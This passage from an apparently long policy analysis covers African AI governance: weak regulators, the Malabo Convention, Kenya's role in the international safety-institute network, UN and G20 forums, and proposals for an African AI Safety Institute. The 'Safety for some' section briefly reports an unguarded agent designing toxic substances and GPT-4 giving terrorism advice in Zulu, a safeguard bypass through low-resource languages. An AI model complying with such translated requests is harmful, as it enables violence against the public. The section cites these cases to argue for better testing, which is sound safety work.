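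An obvious objection is that media short of money and freedom can't do a regulator's job, and the brief's evidence strengthens it. Press freedom is declining, advertising revenue is shrinking, and AI tools that copy articles or divert readers reduce revenue further. Some of the proposed remedies are also risky. Newsrooms funded partly by platforms may find it harder to investigate those platforms, and a government that distributes the proceeds of a digital tax could favour friendly outlets.

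Reporters also lack legal powers. News24 needed only to look up the references in a public document. To find out whether a welfare department's AI system wrongly rejects claims, a reporter would need internal records, which the department could refuse to release. Even after News24 had proved its case, only the government could withdraw the policy.

Timcke and Schroeder asked for independent oversight mechanisms as well as a freer press, so the objection does not defeat their proposal, as it would if they wanted journalists to replace regulators. The South African case supports their more modest position. Journalists can expose a failure that officials have missed, but someone with legal authority must then act on it.

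### AI security and the Malabo Convention

In *AI security risk in Africa*, a July policy brief, Timcke (2025) argues that weak institutions are also a security problem. Weak and uneven digital infrastructure leaves African states more exposed to attacks on critical services, excessive surveillance and AI-enabled misinformation. The risks are greatest where technical capacity is limited and rules are fragmented. Poor cybersecurity discourages the digital investment and cross-border trade that governments need to pay for better protection.

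Fragmented rules matter because attacks cross borders. A criminal in one country might use a server in a second to send cloned voices to bank customers in a third. Even competent, well-funded police in the third country may be unable to pursue the case if the second has no law that lets it preserve and share the server's records, or no office to handle the request.

Timcke calls for a coordinated continental approach with stronger institutions, a revised Malabo Convention that covers AI-specific threats, and cybersecurity policy centred on protecting rights. The emphasis on rights matters because a government could also use the new equipment and staff to monitor its critics.

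The AU's 2014 convention on cybersecurity and data protection has been in force since June 2023. Yilma and Wodajo say it deals with these subjects in an "exceedingly abbreviated manner". Before enough states had ratified it, many governments passed their own laws based directly on European Union and Council of Europe models.

This history makes revising the treaty look like the weakest part of Timcke's proposal. States would presumably have to ratify the changes, and most AU members had not joined the original treaty when it took effect. A revised text could still serve as model wording for national laws and a basis for police cooperation. But a new offence of AI-enabled fraud achieves little in a country without trained investigators, so strengthening institutions should probably come first.

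### When strategies stand in for governance

Yilma and Wodajo see a similar problem with AI strategies. They argue that African policymakers will be "settling for less" than other regions unless laws and working institutions follow. In 2025 they knew of AI bills in only two African countries, Morocco and Ethiopia.

Their comparison with Europe suggests that some patience is reasonable. The EU took six years to go from its AI strategy in 2018 to its AI Act in 2024. Most African strategies are much newer than the EU's, though Mauritius's also dates from 2018.

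Ethiopia has gone further than most, but its arrangements show that giving a body clear responsibility isn't enough. The Ethiopian AI Institute develops and sells AI products, drafts national policy and law, helps the police with AI-related crime, and regulates private AI research and development. It could therefore regulate its own competitors. The draft law would ban some AI systems and add criminal penalties, which makes the conflict of interest more serious.

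African leaders publish ambitious plans before they can carry them out. In *Strategic paradox*, Turobov (2025) examined 99 AU policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024. Most of the documents were communiqués or broader digital policies, and few had any binding force. He concludes that the AU treats the lack of electricity, connectivity and institutions as a reason to act, and uses plans to attract resources and political support. He sees a danger that its ambitions will become disconnected from the institutions needed to enforce and fund them.

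South Africa's drafters also proposed institutions first and looked for money later. This can be sensible, because a finance ministry is unlikely to fund a regulator that nobody has proposed, but it fails if the money never arrives. Turobov's evidence comes from AU texts, which are a better guide to what leaders promise than to what national regulators can do.

### Whether the missing ingredient is leverage

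In *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* (Sidney 2026), Arthur Sidney, an American lawyer and policy strategist, argues that African governments already regulate AI through laws on data protection, automated decisions, cybersecurity and public purchasing. For example, a data protection law can determine which data a company may use to train a model, even if the law never mentions AI. Sidney worries, however, about what he calls "governance without power".

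Timcke uses "power" to mean leverage that companies can't ignore. It can come from a large market, big public contracts, control of infrastructure and data, or the ability to audit firms and punish them. He thinks that Kenya, Uganda and Malawi have in some respects written more explicit rules on automated authority than the United States has, but that they lack the bargaining power and enforcement reach to make sure those rules are followed.

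South Africa's experience partly supports Timcke's view. The country's data protection law, which already limits automated decisions, stayed in force after the AI policy was withdrawn. But according to the policy, South Africa lacked laws and institutional capacity designed for AI-specific risks such as biased algorithms. Existing law may cover a company's use of personal data but not every risk from AI.

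Kenya offers a better test, because it already had a relevant law in force. Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to create digital identities, committed several breaches of Kenya's 2019 Data Protection Act, according to a study by Grace Mutung'u, Aaron Martin and Magdalena Brewczynska that Yilma and Wodajo summarise. The study found problems with enforcing the Act against the foreign company behind the project, particularly over the processing and deletion of data.

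Sidney disagrees with Timcke less than it first appears. His definition of leverage includes the capacity to audit and impose penalties, so a government that follows his advice still needs the money and skilled staff that Timcke and his colleagues found missing from South Africa's plans. Sidney adds most on bargaining, because even a well-staffed regulator in a small country may lose to a company that can afford to leave.

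Timcke's main remedy is for African governments to agree on common baseline rules and write them into shared purchasing requirements. If ten health ministries demanded the same right to audit an AI system, a supplier would have more to lose by refusing them all than by refusing one. Each ministry, or an office they paid for together, would then need people able to do the audit.

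## African exclusion from global AI governance and the proposed safety institute

Shared purchasing rules would help African governments deal with suppliers, but many of the tests and standards those suppliers follow come from international forums where Africans have little say. A country may have no seat in a forum, or have a seat but no influence over its agenda. In other cases, its delegates may be free to raise a problem but lack evidence that others must take seriously.

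Suppose a health ministry suspects that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Hausa. If the country has a seat on a global AI governance body, its delegate can raise the concern, and with some influence the delegate can get medical errors in African languages onto the body's programme. But the developer can still reply that its own tests found nothing wrong, and the delegate can't rebut this if nobody has tested the chatbot in Hausa. Timcke doesn't distinguish between lacking a seat, lacking influence and lacking evidence, but his proposed African AI Safety Institute would mainly address the lack of evidence.

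### Kenya's seat in the safety network

After the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain in 2023, several governments set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test AI models and study their risks. In November 2024 an international network of these institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. Kenya was a founding member and the only African one, as KBC reported in *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*.

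The network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Kenya is still the only African country among the ten members named in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's account of a meeting in Seoul.

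Kenya's influence is harder to judge. By the Seoul meeting, the network had finished its first guidance for outside evaluators, on topics such as choosing tests and making results comparable. The institutes of Singapore, Canada and France wrote companion papers. Kenya did not, but neither did most other members, so this is weak evidence about its influence.

In 2025 Kenya was the only member of the network without a safety institute, so it was helping to agree on testing methods without a dedicated body to apply them. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo credits Kenya with joining the network and creating a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out new AI applications, but says the country still needs the technical capacity to test advanced models from abroad. Orembo works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee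 for Kenya's AI policy.

### The United Nations

A lack of seats is a smaller problem at the UN, where almost every African state is a member. Africans also sat on the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which began work in 2023. Philip Thigo, who represented Kenya in San Francisco, was one of them, according to allAfrica's *Stakeholders call for balanced AI regulations*. Another member told Africa Renewal that the group had "no taboo subjects".

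Research ICT Africa's *Submission on AI security risk in Africa and global governance*, made to this body, is dated 3 October 2023. It names no individual authors, so the argument can't be attributed to Timcke, though it is similar to his later security brief. Its summary defines the risk as harm from AI-powered cyberattacks and data breaches. The think tank argued that this harm falls most heavily on those "least prepared and capable of dealing with it", especially in Africa. One failed system can cause others to fail, and ordinary risk assessments tend to miss the effects on people who depend on these systems.

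Research ICT Africa's *AI risk and cybersecurity*, which describes a related project, makes the stronger claim that the global political economy "tends to impose" this risk on those least able to reduce it. Poor preparation explains why an attack does more damage, but it doesn't show that anyone else imposed the risk. That claim would need evidence that, for example, suppliers give African customers weaker protection or slower repairs.

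The milder claim has since gained support from a UN scientific panel on AI, whose preliminary report in July 2026 found that AI risks fall disproportionately on the Global South because of existing vulnerabilities, limited local infrastructure and dependence on foreign technology. But a country with few online services gives attackers less to disrupt. The most exposed countries are probably those that have moved banking and government services online faster than they have secured them.

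Research ICT Africa also commented on the advisory body's interim report. It welcomed the concern about a few states and companies receiving most of AI's benefits, but wanted more on the causes of inequality and on redress and redistribution (*RIA provides feedback on the UN's interim report on AI governance*, 2024). So African concerns were already partly on the UN's agenda, although nothing shows that the submission put them there.

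The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* (2026) describes it as a two-day meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society. Orembo reports that the safety session was about making national rules compatible, which left little room to discuss what safety means. A South African delegate called for frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries.

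The scientific panel told the meeting that AI systems had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides", an example of the errors that ordinary safety tests can miss. So an important UN report did include harms that matter in Africa, but Orembo complains that tests of the most advanced models rarely cover the languages in which such mistakes happen.

A government's participation does not ensure that everyone in its country is represented. In its submission to the Dialogue, the African Observatory on Responsible AI said that the underrepresented included grassroots groups, data labellers, small AI companies and speakers of languages with little digital text. It asked for travel money and for meetings in African cities. In a modest step towards building expertise, Kenya's JKUAT, a public university, became a founding member of a UN-supported network for AI training and capacity, launched in Geneva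 the day before the Dialogue.

### The G20

Africa had its greatest influence at the G20 in 2025. South Africa, a longtime member of this group of major economies, held the presidency that year, and the African Union had joined in 2023. At the Johannesburg summit that November, leaders launched the AI for Africa Initiative, a voluntary platform to widen access to computing power, training, representative datasets and infrastructure. TechCabal's *Africa at the centre* asked whether it would attract substantial funding and who would run it.

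Evaluators need these resources, so the initiative could also help with evidence. But the G20 presidency passed to the United States for 2026, and days after the Johannesburg summit President Trump said he would not invite South Africa to the next one. The AU is a permanent member, but a country that shapes the agenda through a one-year presidency can lose that influence quickly.

### Timcke's proposal for an institute

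When Timcke proposed the institute in December 2024, he first pointed to the "shadow regulation" that comes with imported technology. He added that governments usually regulate only after a problem appears, and that large technology firms know far more about people than people know about the firms' systems. He also feared that companies would use Africa as a testing ground. An institute could examine AI systems on Africans' behalf and give them more say in how the technology develops.

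He suggested a long list of tasks:

- study how AI models work;
- find uses of AI that address African problems;
- assess effects on society, including racial bias, damage to cultural and creative work, and social division;
- examine supply chains and watch for misuse in war and propaganda;
- help align AI policies across the continent.

Timcke wanted three kinds of transparency. If a welfare department used AI to choose which families receive a grant, **technological transparency** would show how the system was built and what data it uses. **Objective transparency** would reveal its purpose, since a system meant to find the poorest families will behave differently from one meant to cut spending. **Decision-level transparency** would give a rejected family the reasons for the decision. This may be the hardest kind to provide, because a chatbot can write a plausible explanation that doesn't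 match how it reached its answer.

Timcke acknowledged that the institute would have scarce resources and that African institutions already struggle to examine the most advanced models before release. He saw this as a chance to develop methods that rely more on local knowledge. This is only partly convincing, because although local knowledge helps testers ask better questions, finding out whether a model can carry out a complex cyberattack also takes computing power and specialist staff.

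The other danger was that the institute would become "a mere legitimation tool for corporate technological agendas". A company could pay for its work, for example, then cite the institute's approval when selling to governments. Timcke proposed guarding against this by having the institute study economic structures and power as well as technology. Critical research would help, but the institute could still lose the money for its staff if a sponsor disliked its findings and withdrew, so it would also need several funders and a firm right to publish unwelcome results.

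### Safety for some

Timcke returned to the subject in a webinar on 9 September 2025. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* reports that another speaker, Darlington Akogo of the company minoHealth AI, described prompting an AI agent without safety guardrails to design toxic substances. The results suggested that people with little expertise might be able to misuse such tools. Timcke responded that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some".

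The remark is about who is protected. A model may be safe for most of the people its developers had in mind and unsafe for others. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) reports that language models tend to make more false claims in African languages than in English. It also cites an older model, GPT-4, which gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu. For Timcke, justice also includes the economic effects of AI, such as lost jobs and dependence on companies that control data.

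The remark fits mistranslation and job losses better than Akogo's example. A safeguard that stops someone from making a biological weapon protects people in Nairobi as well as London. But the Zulu case shows why rich countries should care about African languages too, because an attacker anywhere could translate a request into Zulu to get around the safeguard.

Timcke then called for an African institute that works across borders, coordination across the continent, and transparency about the technology and its decisions. He also wanted more African expertise, AI built with varied languages, cultures and political data, and governance that considers jobs and dependence on others' data. He compared AI safety to peacekeeping because it would require cooperation among governments, security agencies and many others. The need for such broad cooperation explains why he wanted a continental body,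 but it also adds to the work that body would have to do.

### The 25-author agenda

The webinar introduced a paper from August 2025, Segun, Adams and colleagues' *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. Timcke is one of its 25 authors. They took their three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science for governments:

- **Malicious use:** people use AI to cause harm. Activists in Zimbabwe, for example, fear that facial recognition cameras in Bulawayo could serve political surveillance.
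- **Malfunction:** an AI system fails. It may make mistakes because its training data came mainly from Europe and North America, or a power cut may interrupt a diagnostic tool.
- **Systemic risk:** widespread use of AI harms society or the environment. Customer service jobs may disappear, and data centres may use scarce water.

Segun and colleagues proposed a five-part plan:

- base AI policy on human rights, especially those of the people most exposed to economic and social harm;
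- create an African AI Safety Institute;
- teach the public about AI;
- build an early warning system for AI-driven disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages;
- hold an annual AU forum on AI safety and security.

The early warning system would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation across social media, messaging and radio. Yet the same authors warn that many African leaders do not tolerate opposition and could misuse AI for surveillance. A government could also use the system to scan messages for criticism, and the plan has no detailed rules to prevent this.

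The forum builds on the annual conference promised in the AU strategy. Segun and colleagues want it to last at least ten years, publish a yearly report on risks and incidents, and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of African users. The negotiating role could be the most useful, if member states agreed on what to ask for.

### What the 26.8 per cent measures

The paper's best-known figure is that only 26.8 per cent of the African states measured showed "any concrete activity" on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. It comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covered 138 countries, 41 of them in Africa. Researchers looked for government frameworks, government actions or work by non-state actors, and found at least one of these in 11 of the 41 African countries.

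A country could qualify on evidence from non-state actors alone, such as an active university or charity, even if its government had done nothing. The standard for government evidence was also low. Kenya was the only African country with evidence of all three kinds, but part of that evidence was a digital masterplan calling for a future AI strategy that would ensure safety. The paper also mentions Ghana, Morocco and Rwanda as notable for their efforts, citing a policy framework still in preparation in Ghana's case.

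The data also predate the AU strategy and South Africa's 2024 policy framework, since researchers collected them between November 2021 and November 2023. The sample left out fourteen AU members. The figure is therefore reasonable evidence that safety work was rare three years ago, but it cannot show how many African states are active now.

### What a small institute could do

Four related proposals differ in how much they would give the new body to do and where they would put it:

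| Proposal | Where it would sit | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Timcke, December 2024 | Not specified | Technical research, social effects, supply chains and policy alignment |
| Wiaterek and colleagues, May 2025 | A task force set up through the Africa AI Council | Safety checks on models in use, research and advice to governments |
| Segun and colleagues, August 2025 | A continental institute with no named parent body | Tests of African-made models, research on regional risks and policy |
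| Orembo, July 2026 | An institute working through the AU | Safety evidence from African languages and settings |

Timcke's version of the institute is too broad for a small organisation. Aligning 55 countries' policies is slow political work that depends on good relations with governments, while testing AI systems requires technical staff who can publish results that embarrass those governments. A new institute would probably earn trust faster by starting with tests. France's paper for the international network sensibly suggests that evaluators with limited resources identify the decision a test will inform, begin with something simple, and do more only if the first results justify it.

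For example, the institute could ask several medical chatbots to translate 500 medication instructions into Hausa and Amharic. Nurses who speak those languages would mark each translation as safe, unclear or dangerous. The institute would publish the error rates and examples, and health ministries could refuse to buy any chatbot that made too many dangerous mistakes. The test would be fairly cheap, and developers would find the results hard to dismiss.

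This test would not require special access to models. The institute could pay for the chatbots like any other customer, or download models whose developers allow it. Developers can change a commercial chatbot later, so the institute would have to record the version and repeat the test.

Existing institutes often rely on voluntary arrangements with developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, and developers could refuse an African institute this access. Segun and colleagues add that Africa's shortage of computing power makes complex automated tests difficult. The institute might do better to join tests run by other members of the international network than to repeat them alone.

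Money for the institute would be harder to find. According to the International Science Council (2026), most funding for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies. The African Observatory describes a cycle in which African governance initiatives start from nothing, run out of funds and collapse. Foreign governments may be safer sponsors than the companies whose products an institute tests, but their priorities can change. A small regular contribution from African states would give the institute more independence, even if outsiders paid for computers and individual projects.

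Whether the proposed institute would duplicate the Africa AI Council depends on what the council becomes. Smart Africa initiated the council, and leaders endorsed it at the Kigali summit. Its main purpose is to help African economies develop and use AI, and Joanna Wiaterek and colleagues expected it to avoid heavy regulation. They wanted it to convene a temporary group of safety experts, then set up a permanent task force. Three months later, Wiaterek and Cecil Abungu also joined others in calling for a separate institute.

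Running both would waste scarce experts' time, since the two bodies' research and testing would overlap. The council could bring governments together quickly, but its enthusiasm for AI adoption makes it poorly suited to host an organisation that may have to advise governments against buying an AI product. A separate institute that advised the council would avoid much of this conflict.

### Orembo's regional institute and what exists now

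Orembo gives the institute a clearer purpose by distinguishing model risks, which come from what a model can do, from deployment risks, which arise when people use it in a particular place. A model might pass every test of whether it helps with biological weapons and still harm patients by translating badly. A credit-scoring system might exclude informal workers because they have no formal records. She thinks safety institutes concentrate on model risks and assume that courts, regulators and journalists will deal with much of the rest.

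Her criticism is largely fair, but the network's interests are widening. Singapore's companion paper is about testing whole AI systems in realistic conditions, rather than the underlying models alone. African researchers could contribute evidence on this subject that the other members lack.

Orembo proposes a regional institute because few African countries could afford a sophisticated testing body of their own. It would share experts, build on existing AU policies and work with civil society groups, which often hear about harm before officials do. Timcke also wanted a cross-border institution, but Orembo is more specific about where it should be housed and what evidence it should produce. Her plan would still depend on AU members to fund it and act on its findings.

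No continental institute of this kind appears to exist as of early December 2026. The closest is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the University of Cape Town runs with the Global Center on AI Governance. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) lists Canada's IDRC and Britain's foreign ministry as supporters. According to its *About the Hub* page, the hub offers researchers fellowships and computing resources, and gives policymakers technical help. It already does some of what Segun and colleagues wanted, but it is a university project without a mandate from African governments.

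Eswatini launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence with the company AICE Africa on 27 October 2026. According to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026), the centre will first use AI to improve the national standards authority's operations, then offer training and services to others. A laboratory to test AI systems with African languages, data and infrastructure is still a proposal. The centre cannot offer certification until it has reliable test methods, qualified staff and accreditation.
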